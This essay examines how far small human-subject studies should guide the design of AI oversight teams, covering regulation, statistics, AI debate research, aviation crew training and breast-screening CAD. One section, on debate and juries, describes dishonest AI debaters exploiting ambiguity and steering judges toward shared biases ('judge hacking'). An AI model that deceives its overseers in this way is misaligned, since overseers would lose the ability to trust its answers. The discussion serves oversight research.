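# How much should small human-subject studies shape the design of AI oversight teams?

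## Oversight teams and the experiments done on them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking what an AI system produces or does and stepping in when something is wrong. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity: somebody has to assign it to particular people, train them and make room for it in the organisation. They judge its success by whether harm from the system becomes less likely and less severe. An oversight team is the group given this job. Hospitals, banks and AI companies have to decide who should be on such a team and how its members should work together. Much of the direct evidence on those decisions comes from experiments in which researchers show people AI outputs and count the errors they catch. Many of these experiments are small, and it is an open question how far they should guide an institution's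 choices.

### Overseers, raters and red teams

An overseer monitors an AI system in use and can correct or stop it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where software checks CT images of the head for bleeding. Radiologists and emergency doctors see the software's flags and make the urgent decisions. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the software performs. Oversight in this example ranges from immediate checks on one patient's report to reviews of aggregate figures over weeks, which end with developers retraining the software.

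Raters score or compare AI outputs for training or evaluation. A rater might read two chatbot answers to a question about mixing painkillers and mark the more accurate one. Developers use many such marks to train the model to give the kind of answer raters prefer, so a rater's blind spots can end up in a system the rater never sees in use.

A red team is a group of people who try to make an AI system fail so that developers can fix the failures. One member might pose as a bank employee and try to talk a customer-service chatbot into revealing a stranger's balance. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) defines red teaming of language models broadly, as participants interacting with the model "to help uncover incorrect or harmful behaviors". Some red teamers work outside the company whose model they attack. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study with 17 people in or close to red teaming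 in China, includes staff of technology companies, outsourced workers and employees of independent testing firms.

### What an institution has to decide

A second person looking at each case can catch what the first one missed, but only if the two tend to miss different things. A third adds to the expense and may catch little more.

Most employees who do red teaming have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters, according to research that *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* cites. Employers can train them, hire other specialists or bring in outsiders, and practice varies a good deal. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) catalogues human red-teaming exercises, some with expert red teamers, some with specialists in a subject such as medicine, and some with crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks online. The exercises ranged in size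 from under 100 people to 1,000 or more. People worked alone in some, such as that of Ganguli and colleagues (2022), and in teams in others, such as that of Schulhoff and colleagues (2023).

If several people judge the same case, they can discuss it or vote. Discussion gives the only member who spotted the problem a chance to persuade the rest, but it also gives that chance to a confident member who is wrong. A vote keeps the judgements independent but loses the reasons behind them. Some institutions may prefer to combine the two by having everyone record an answer alone before the discussion.

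Seeing an AI system's suggestion first can also lead reviewers into error. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. Researchers call this tendency to go along with a machine's output automation bias. Hiding the suggestion until the radiologist has committed to a reading might help, but that is an inference from the result and needs its own test, since it takes extra time and might also lead radiologists to ignore good suggestions.

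Finally, an organisation chart can misrepresent who has the final say. According to EDPS, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

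### The rules now taking shape

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a class that includes uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. *Article 14* of the Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay aware of their own automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context.

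The article leaves the number of overseers open for nearly every system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face in a camera feed against a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are some of the most likely uses. Recital 73 of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the two people may come from one organisation or several, and that one may be the person operating the system.

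Having two people check each match separately helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose that each verifier wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, the pair will let through 20% × 20% = 4% of false matches. If they go wrong on exactly the same faces, because the same blurred pictures fool them both or because one defers to the other, the figure stays at 20%. Real pairs will probably fall somewhere between, and it takes an experiment to find out where. Using two verifiers also means rejecting more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 10% of them, a pair whose mistakes are unrelated will reject 19%.

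Article 14 does not bind anyone yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already has a guideline on how to meet the article, with a part on the biometric check.

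In the United States the deadlines are closer and the commitments are voluntary. On 3 December 2026 the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies also committed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, also lists a roadmap for technical safety controls by the end of December and a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, which the companies "aim" to hold by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Stan's list does not cover how many people an internal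 team needs, what they should know or how they should settle a disagreement, so the six companies will have to decide this themselves within weeks.

Bank supervision is moving in the same direction. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has issued a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, which the administration now calls "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework has a section on human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls. Human-in-the-loop usually means that a person approves each decision before it takes effect, while human-on-the-loop means that a person watches and can intervene.

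The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives explicit advice on who should be in the team. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary risk-management framework, recommends that decisions about AI risk should be informed by a team with diverse demographics, disciplines, experience, expertise and backgrounds (Govern 3.1). In the introduction, NIST argues that a diverse team contributes to more open sharing of ideas and assumptions, which can bring problems to the surface, but it cites no study to support this.

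The companion Playbook uses stronger wording, describing a team with diverse experience, disciplines and backgrounds as "better equipped to carry out risk management". NIST lists nine readings after the entry. Two are magazine articles, from *MIT Sloan Management Review* and *Harvard Business Review*. Others include a field experiment on biased programmers and biased data, an article on diversity in work groups, and a paper on top management teams and innovation. Going by the titles, none is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of the results of many studies, which is the kind of evidence needed to support a general claim about teams. NIST also does not link any of the nine to the claim.

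The wording on diverse teams in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) may not last. The framework's web page now has a notice that a revision is in progress and that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to eliminate references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Neither keeping nor deleting the sentence would show whether diverse teams catch more errors, which has to be measured.

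### How an experiment on oversight works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to test whether an oversight arrangement meets the law. An auditor can use a checklist, which might cover whether there is a stop button, whether the overseer has had training and whether anybody has told the overseer about automation bias. Alternatively, researchers can have overseers monitor a system for a set time and observe whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should. A checklist is cheap, but an ineffective arrangement can pass it. The experiment measures effectiveness directly, but it takes money and expertise, and an institution may have to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff.

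In an invented but typical case, an insurer uses an AI system to summarise claims files and wants to know whether its three-person review teams should discuss each summary or vote on it without talking. The researchers recruit 180 people, who might be claims staff or, because they are easier to recruit, students or online workers. A computer randomly sorts them into 60 teams of three and assigns 30 teams to each procedure. Because the assignment is random, the two groups don't differ systematically in experience, patience or anything else about the people, so only the procedure and chance can explain a difference in the results.

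Every team then receives the same 40 summaries, along with the files. The researchers have planted an error in ten of the summaries, so they know the right answer for each one, which real overseers seldom do. They count how many of the ten errors each team catches. They also count false alarms among the 30 sound summaries, because a team that flagged everything would catch every error and still be useless. Then they compare the averages. If the discussing teams catch 7 errors on average and the voting teams catch 6, the result can indicate that discussion helped, but it doesn't identify the mediator, which is the aspect of discussion that helped.

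This study had 180 participants, but the researchers assigned and scored them in teams of three, so they have only 60 results to compare, 30 in each group. People who have just discussed a case do not give independent answers to it. The study also has only ten errors for teams to find. Perhaps two of them concern an obscure exclusion clause that one member in three happens to know about, which is the kind of error that discussion helps with. Those two could then produce most of the difference between the groups. Recruiting another thousand people would not fix this, since they would all be looking at the same ten errors.

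The experiments that EDPS describes can be small in some respects and large in others. If each of the 27 radiologists read all 50 mammograms, they produced 1,350 readings, but the result still rests on only 27 people and 50 images. A 2021 experiment had 220 clinicians choose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when a wrong AI recommendation came with a limited, easily understood explanation. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending and found no tendency to follow a fair system's recommendations over an unfair one's. These experiments had many participants but tested only two AI systems, one designed to reduce bias and one not, and adding participants does not reduce the risk that the result reflects an oddity in either system.

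### The statistical terms

In the insurer's study, the effect size, or how large the difference is, is one extra error caught out of ten. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. If team scores have a standard deviation of two errors, the standardised effect size is 1/2, or 0.5.

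A confidence interval is a range of values for the true effect that are reasonably compatible with the data. With 30 teams on each side, the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the difference, is 2 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 0.52 errors. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so here it runs from just below 0 to just above 2. If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. For the insurer, discussion may have no benefit, or about twice the benefit the averages suggest. Because the interval includes zero, the result is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large less than 5% of the time if the two procedures were equally good.

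Suppose discussion really does help teams catch one more error in ten. A study of this size would still find a significant difference a little less than half the time. This probability is called the study's statistical power, and researchers usually aim for 80%, which here takes about 64 teams on each side. The insurer would need 384 people instead of 180 to detect an effect that it might well consider worth having.

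Correlation (r) measures how closely two quantities follow a linear relation, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. If the correlation between a team's average experience and the number of errors it catches is 0.3, differences in experience account for 0.3², or 9%, of the variation in errors caught. At a correlation of 0.1, they account for 1%. The researchers did not assign experience at random, so the correlation alone does not show that experience caused teams to catch more errors. The more experienced people may also have had more time.

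Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. The insurer's researchers could compare errors caught, false alarms, speed or confidence. If discussion made no difference and the four measures were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the 5% level would be about 19% (1 − 0.95⁴). If the researchers name errors caught as their main measure in advance, they cannot quietly switch to speed afterwards.

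External validity is whether a result holds for other people, tasks, settings and AI systems. How well students catch planted errors on a quiet afternoon may not predict how well claims staff catch errors at the end of a long shift. In its framework, NIST asks that evaluations with human subjects represent the relevant population and that testers demonstrate a system's performance under conditions like those in which it will be used. Langer and colleagues expect that findings may not transfer well from one oversight context to another, and suggest that oversight requirements may have to rest on high-quality meta-analyses.

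Construct validity concerns whether the tasks and measures capture what the study is meant to examine. If the planted errors are wrong dates but the insurer worries about summaries that leave out the decisive fact, a high score reflects skill at proofreading, not at noticing omissions. The problem is worse for some of the states of mind in Article 14. Langer and colleagues point out that it is hard to test whether an overseer understands a system's limitations or is aware of automation bias.

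NIST is also working on methods for a related kind of study. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST asked on 24 November for public comment on a draft about measuring "uplift", which is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it.

### Three answers

An insurer, or a company that must have a safety team in place by the end of the month, could respond to a small study in three ways. It could act on the result now, on the grounds that it has to pick some procedure anyway and a weak experiment is better than habit or a manager's hunch. It could hold back, because small studies can exaggerate an effect or even get its direction wrong, and a rule based on one may be hard to remove once it is in a manual. Or it could match the evidence to the decision, so that a small study is enough for a cheap change it can undo next month, but a legal requirement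 covering every overseer in a country needs much more.

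## The case for acting on small studies now

Since 2019, AI safety researchers have supplied much of the reasoning for acting on a small study immediately. But they were arguing for running experiments on people early, which is not quite the same as using the results to plan staffing.

### People standing in for AI systems

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, started from the fact that AI training depends on human raters. Even excellent machine learning cannot make up for raters who are biased or who lack the ability to judge what they are rating. Irving and Askell thought only experiments on people could show how serious this problem was.

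Irving and Askell's main example was AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Suppose somebody asks where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known neither fact but can now choose. The hope is that the most convincing argument will be the true one, but this depends on the judge. Debate should improve the answers if the judge drops a bias once somebody points it out, but if the judge welcomes anything that confirms the bias, training will produce debaters that exploit it. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works when judges are above some threshold of ability, but they did not know whether people were above it.

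No AI system in 2019 could hold such a debate in ordinary language, so they proposed using people as the debaters too. The judge in the future system would be human, so researchers could already study that half of it. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," they wrote. They also expected alignment to get harder as AI systems became more capable, so an early failure would leave more time to try something else.

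Irving and Askell's own trials were very small. In one, two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. One player told the truth about the animal, the other lied, and at the end each could reveal a single pixel. The honest player usually won by making the liar commit to claims about smaller and smaller parts of the picture. Irving and Askell were wary of this result because a judge could expose a human liar just by asking both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, and an AI system might have no trouble lying that fast.

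In another trial, two people who knew theoretical computer science debated in front of a layperson, who sided with the liar. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never realised it. For the next debate, on a different question, the researchers let the judge ask questions throughout, and every judge identified the honest side. A single failed debate was enough to expose a fault in the procedure. It is unclear whether the change works in general, and Irving and Askell warned readers not to treat the transcript as real data.

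They set no sample size for the experiments they wanted. They asked for enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, and noted that testing many variants of debate would make this harder. In the essay, they estimated that training a very advanced AI system might require thousands to tens of thousands of people having millions to tens of millions of short interactions, but that estimate was not for the experiments. In their announcement on OpenAI's website, they added that the company was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists.

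The essay's discussion of comparisons is its most useful part for an institution. An experiment on simple tasks might show that one form of debate is reliably better than another, even though it is unlikely to show that either will be 90% reliable with future AI systems. Irving and Askell thought the comparative result was more likely to carry over. An insurer choosing between discussion and voting only needs to know which is better. Irving and Askell's main worry about the programme was that an experiment would lead people to approve a scheme that does not work.

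### The UK AI Security Institute's research list

Researchers at OpenAI continued this work with human debaters. In a progress report, *Writeup*, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano (2020) set a target that judges identify the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. The trials showed that a dishonest debater could win by using ambiguous language or by making a long argument whose flaw was too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano proposed a form of cross-examination to counter the ambiguity, and theorists later designed a new version of debate to deal with the hidden flaws.

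The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asks for more work of this kind in *Cognitive Science*, its 2025 list of research priorities. It wants small-scale trial experiments on oversight procedures, with people taking the place of AI systems that aren't yet capable enough. Its stated aim is to improve later studies, which is more modest than settling how an institution should work.

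Much of the rest of the list consists of questions that someone designing an oversight team might ask. UK AISI wants to know whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, whether pooling several raters' answers helps, and whether raters do better if they talk first. It asks whether giving raters more time to reflect is worth getting fewer ratings. It also wants trials of how people audit suspicious actions by AI agents. An auditor may see activity that is nearly all harmless, which makes it hard to keep paying attention.

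The institute has a practical reason for its interest. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, drafted one for AI systems trained by debate. It depends on several technical conditions and on "good human input". Progress on the technical conditions would not make the human input any better. In a more recent paper, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, broaden the point. People's judgements enter at every stage, from choosing training data to overseeing a system at work, and yet researchers have studied those judgements surprisingly little. The paper names five bottlenecks:

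- biased judgement that shifts with context
- values that people dispute
- limited attention and throughput
- difficulty in reasoning about what would have happened otherwise
- checks that need more expertise than the checker has

### Juries for AI debates

The jury proposal responds to a weakness in debate. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a long argument into smaller and smaller claims, and the human judge rules only on a claim at the end of a branch. This saves a lot of human time, but it lets the debaters influence which claim the judge sees. A dishonest debater gains little from this if the judge's mistakes are random, but if they are systematic, training can produce debaters that repeatedly steer towards them. Irving notes in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that UK AISI's safety case and Anthropic's research agenda both identify systematic errors as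 a weak point.

In their 2026 paper *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata call the exploitation of these errors judge hacking. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the paper makes a theoretical case that a jury could reduce the problem. Jurors with different blind spots would outvote those the debaters had fooled. In a talk at Cambridge, *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) called juries a "partial remedy" because they help when the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining votes can amplify the error when jurors share a bias.

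Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Eleven jurors vote without talking. Each is right 90% of the time on ordinary claims, but only 30% of the time on claims that touch a bias they all share. The majority is almost never wrong on ordinary claims, but it is right only about 8% of the time on the others, far less often than one juror alone. If one claim in ten touches the bias, the jury will be right about 91% of the time overall and a single judge 84%, so an experiment with randomly chosen claims would favour the jury. But debaters trained to win would not choose claims at random. If they steered every round to claims that touch the shared bias, the jury would do far worse than the single judge it had replaced. This is why Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider it crucial to test a jury on the worst claims that debaters could reach, and not only on average ones.

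Shared errors also limit what extra jurors can add. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of AI models as judges, uses a formula that applies equally to people. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

ε(1 − ε)/K × [1 + (K − 1)ρ].

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging eleven judges cuts the variance to 1/11 of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.3, it falls only to 4/11, about what 2.75 independent judges would achieve. At that correlation, a panel of any size can do no better than about 3.3 independent judges.

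Voudouris, Witte and Akata leave open how a jury should use its members' confidence, how varied the members should be, whether they should deliberate, and whether some could be AI systems. Carro and colleagues ran experiments on all four questions before the end of the year, and they describe their jury results as preliminary.

### The argument and its premises

None of these researchers recommends that a company adopt a procedure because of one small study. But their reasons for experimenting early, together with the pressure that institutions are under, make up an argument for doing so:

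1. Somebody will design the oversight team, with or without good evidence.
2. Without the small study, that person will usually rely on intuition or habit.
3. A weak signal is better than none.
4. AI systems change too fast for anyone to wait for a large trial.

The six companies that promised the White House they would have internal safety teams by 31 December plainly need to make a decision. Other organisations often have less need to. A bank that is deciding whether to change a working review procedure can usually keep it for another year. Irving and Askell themselves thought delay was usually a safe fallback when an AI system's next step might be catastrophic, because people could gather more data in the meantime. Many staffing rules can also wait for more data.

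Much current practice can fairly be called habit, and NIST's advice on diverse teams included no evidence that they catch more errors. Still, an institution that ignores a small AI study may have other research to use. Irving and Askell drew on Philip Tetlock's work on forecasting, which showed that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, kept their lead for years and did even better in teams. UK AISI points to experiments from 2010 and 2018 on pooled judgement and group discussion. When a small study of AI overseers disagrees with older research of this kind, being about AI does not by itself make it the better guide.

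If the two procedures cost the same and the insurer knows nothing else about them, choosing the one that scored higher in its study beats tossing a coin. The study had a standard error of about 0.52 errors. If discussion really catches one more error in ten, a study of that size will favour discussion about 97% of the time, though the difference will often fall short of statistical significance. If the true advantage is only a quarter of an error, the study will still favour discussion about 69% of the time.

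All of this assumes that the study is unbiased. Suppose that voting is really better by a quarter of an error, but that the researchers happened to plant errors of a kind that discussion is good at catching, which adds half an error to discussion's score. Discussion will then score higher 69% of the time, so an insurer that follows the result will choose the wrong procedure more often than if it tossed a coin. A larger sample would make this worse. With 3,000 teams on each side and the same planted errors, discussion would practically always score higher. The case for acting now holds despite a small sample, but not if the study is biased in this way. The averages won't reveal such a bias, so the insurer has to look at how the researchers chose the errors, the people and the comparison.

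AI systems change quickly. They could not yet serve as debaters in 2019, but by 2026 Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, argue both sides in front of human judges. A trial that takes three years to plan and run may well test AI systems that nobody uses by the time it ends. But a small study goes out of date just as fast if its result depends on the AI system. If the result depends mainly on people, it should last, and a large trial would have been worth the wait. Rapid change is a good reason to run short studies repeatedly, but not to trust any one of them more.

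### Airline crews in a simulator

A well-known small study in aviation influenced how teams work. In 1979 NASA published a study by H. P. Ruffell Smith in which about twenty qualified airline crews, each with a captain, a first officer and a flight engineer, flew a Boeing 747 simulator. The crews first flew an easy leg from Washington to New York. After they set out for London, an oil-pressure problem forced them to shut down an engine and abandon the crossing, and further complications followed.

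Crews made more errors on average when the workload was high, but the number of errors varied enormously between crews, even though all were qualified to fly the aircraft. Crews also differed in the speed and order of their decisions. Ruffell Smith thought these differences seemed related to how well the captain used the people and information available on the flight deck. The evidence for this was thin because he had varied the workload and not how the captains led, so the better captains may also have had better crews. He also didn't test any training.

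Other evidence supported the finding. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while dealing with a landing-gear problem, and ten people died. The US accident investigators recommended training captains in participative management and other crew members in assertiveness. In June 1979 NASA held a workshop for airlines on managing resources on the flight deck, where the simulator results were presented alongside evidence from accidents and interviews with pilots. United began a comprehensive training programme in 1981, and other airlines followed. Airlines had years of voluntary experience with this training, which became known as crew resource management, before the US aviation regulator made it compulsory in the 1990s.

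Later reviews found evidence for some of the training's intended benefits. In 2001 Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 published accounts. Trainees generally liked the courses, learned from them and behaved more as the instructors intended, but the reviewers could not tell whether flying had become safer. In 2008 Paul O'Connor and colleagues pooled 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium effect on knowledge. Robert Helmreich and colleagues had explained in 1999 that accident figures could not show whether the training made flying safer, because accidents are too rare and the airlines' programmes differ too much. Airlines have kept the training anyway, largely because they can observe changes in behaviour in simulators and on ordinary flights.

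## The case for holding back

Some researchers who would hold back want stronger evidence before an institution changes how its people work, and a much larger experiment would provide it. Others doubt that counting planted errors in artificial tasks is a good guide to designing oversight teams, whatever the sample size. They would start from real workplaces, who is accountable for mistakes, and the rights of the people an AI system affects.

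### Nine levels of readiness

In April 2020 a group of behavioural scientists published recommendations for governments dealing with COVID-19. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) replied in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy* that this kind of research was rarely ready for life-and-death decisions. They were mostly psychologists criticising their own field. Its participants are mainly students in rich Western countries, and its estimates are often so imprecise that they barely rule out a trivial effect. A typical study uses a narrow range of materials and relies on questionnaires that few people have checked against behaviour. Independent replications are rare.

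They borrowed a remedy from NASA, which rates a technology from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when it has flown on successful missions. Their own version has nine "evidence readiness levels". With the insurer's AI-written claims summaries as the example, the levels work like this:

| Level | What researchers do | What it could mean for the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Define the problem with the people who would use the solution | Ask claims managers which errors in summaries do the most damage |
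| 2 | Develop the idea with people in the target setting | Ask reviewers about workload and who speaks up in meetings |
| 3 | Review existing studies systematically and check them for bias | Collect earlier experiments on discussion and voting |
| 4 | Check that materials and measures are valid in the setting | Compare the planted errors with real ones |
| 5 | Weigh possible benefits and harms with local experts | Work out what false alarms and slower claims would cost |
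| 6 | Estimate the effect in a pilot sample | Run the experiment with 60 teams of claims staff |
| 7 | Test how the effect varies when little is at stake | Repeat it in several offices on small claims |
| 8 | Test how it varies when more is at stake | Repeat it on large and disputed claims |
| 9 | Apply the result in the real setting and keep evaluating it | Adopt the better procedure and keep counting missed errors |

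IJzerman and colleagues call any evidence at level 3 or below an educated guess. Even a systematic review of all the published studies gets no higher than level 3, because the available statistical corrections do not fully remove publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. IJzerman and colleagues would let advisers speak with confidence from level 7, once researchers have replicated a finding in representative environments.

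The insurer's experiment has the form of a level 6 study, but if the researchers recruited students, invented the errors themselves and never reviewed earlier work, they skipped most of the steps that should come first. IJzerman and colleagues warn that a level 6 study based on weak level 1 work "will be of little use", so such an experiment probably counts as an educated guess. The experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms fits level 6 better, because its participants do the job being studied. It would still have to be repeated in working clinics to reach level 7.

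Readiness levels would also change how researchers talk to decision-makers. Scientists usually hedge weak findings with words like "may" and "could", which IJzerman and colleagues think public discussion generally ignores. A manager would find it harder to ignore a rating of level 3 out of 9.

IJzerman and colleagues take their cautionary example from genetics. An early analysis of 52 patients linked a gene to major depression and set off a great deal of research, but replications failed. Geneticists then pooled their efforts, and some of their studies now include more than a million people. The example is encouraging for research fields, but a company would struggle to find that many overseers. IJzerman and colleagues describe their ladder as very preliminary, and they did not test whether findings on the higher rungs work better in practice.

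### How medicine grades evidence

Medicine has a more established system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which the World Health Organization and many other bodies use to write guidelines. A panel reviews all the studies of one outcome and rates its confidence in the result as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while evidence from observational studies, in which researchers don't assign the treatment, usually starts at low.

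The panel then takes off one or two steps for each serious problem it finds:

- risk of bias, meaning flaws in how researchers ran the studies
- inconsistency, when results differ and nobody can explain why
- indirectness, when the people, procedures or outcomes differ from those the decision concerns
- imprecision, when the plausible range of effects is too wide to decide on
- publication bias

A panel can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies. It can do so when the effect is very large, when the effect grows with the dose, or when the likely confounders (variables that influence both the treatment and the outcome) would have hidden the effect rather than created it.

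The insurer's experiment would start with a rating of high because a computer assigned the teams at random. A panel would probably lower the rating one level for imprecision because the confidence interval was wide. It would lower the rating another level for indirectness if the participants were students, and perhaps two if the planted errors were also unlike real ones. That would leave the evidence rated low or very low.

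People can still act when the evidence is rated low. Under GRADE, panels rate their confidence in the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and what patients value. They occasionally recommend a treatment strongly on weak evidence, for instance when patients would otherwise die.

### Computer-aided detection in breast screening

Breast screening shows what can happen when a tool that did well in tests goes into general use. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist has to accept or dismiss each mark, which is a small version of an overseer's job.

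The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first such system, the ImageChecker, in June 1998. Radiologists were to read each mammogram unaided before looking at the system's marks, a sensible precaution against automation bias. The FDA (1998) reported that the device raised detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. The data came from the manufacturer's own clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms.

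Several early studies tested the software on images that researchers had selected. In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) studied earlier mammograms of women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these earlier images should have led to a recall, an invitation to return for more tests. The software marked the cancer in 89 of them. That is an impressive result, but it doesn't show whether a radiologist on an ordinary day would pick out the right mark from all the wrong ones.

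Other researchers ran reader studies, in which radiologists read a set of cases whose diagnosis was known. One, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, was about as small as many oversight experiments. Nineteen radiologists read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that screening had missed. With the software, they identified 42.1% of the cancers instead of 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer instead of 16.9%.

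In that set of cases, the software gave each radiologist about three more cancers and six more false alarms, which most people would accept. But a quarter of the women in the set had cancer, compared with about five in a thousand in ordinary screening. If the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same among 10,000 women at a screening clinic, the software would find about five more cancers and cause nearly 700 more false alarms. Researchers fill test sets with cancers because otherwise each radiologist would have to read thousands of images, but this understates how many false alarms come with each extra cancer found.

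CAD spread slowly until 2002, when Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, began paying more for it. Radiologists used CAD on fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001, and on 74% of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

The first large comparison from ordinary clinics came out in 2007. A team led by Joshua Fenton analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which had started using CAD between 1998 and 2002. At those seven, specificity, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared, fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. Biopsies rose by a fifth. Radiologists found 4.15 cancers per 1,000 mammograms before they had the software and 4.20 afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They had to look at nearly 2,000 false marks from the software for each mark on a real cancer.

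Even this study was too small to settle the main question. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that radiologists catch, rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 of the women screened with CAD had cancer, so chance could easily explain the increase. Fenton's team estimated that a reliable answer would take about 750,000 mammograms. In a later analysis of 1.6 million, which NEJM Clinician summarised, sensitivity did not change after clinics adopted CAD. Specificity fell from 91.9% to 91.4%, which suggests much less harm than the 2007 results did.

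In 2015 researchers from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a US network of mammography registries, compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists had read with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 129,807 that they had read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with CAD and 91.4% without. Neither difference was significant, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Among the 107 radiologists who had read mammograms both with and without CAD, sensitivity was significantly lower with it (83.3% against 89.6%), although the researchers advised caution about this subgroup. They estimated that CAD cost the US health system more than $400 million a year.

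None of these comparisons was randomised. Clinics chose whether to buy the software, and radiologists may have used it more often on difficult cases. Under GRADE, the evidence against CAD would therefore start at low certainty, even though it covers hundreds of thousands of women.

A randomised trial produced results more favourable to the software. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women in which one reader using CAD performed comparably to two readers, as Yee reported in *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading*. The trial tested CAD as a replacement for a second radiologist, whereas most American clinics already had only one radiologist per mammogram and added the software. Two readers generally catch more small cancers than one, so the trial suggests that CAD can help a single reader,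 but the American comparisons suggest that it usually didn't. Differences in training or in the software might explain the conflicting results, or the comparisons may have missed a real benefit.

### The Swedish trial

In the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), Swedish researchers tested a newer kind of AI by randomly assigning 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI marked suspicious areas, as CAD had done, but it also sent some mammograms to one radiologist and others to two. The researchers were therefore testing a way of staffing the work as well as the software.

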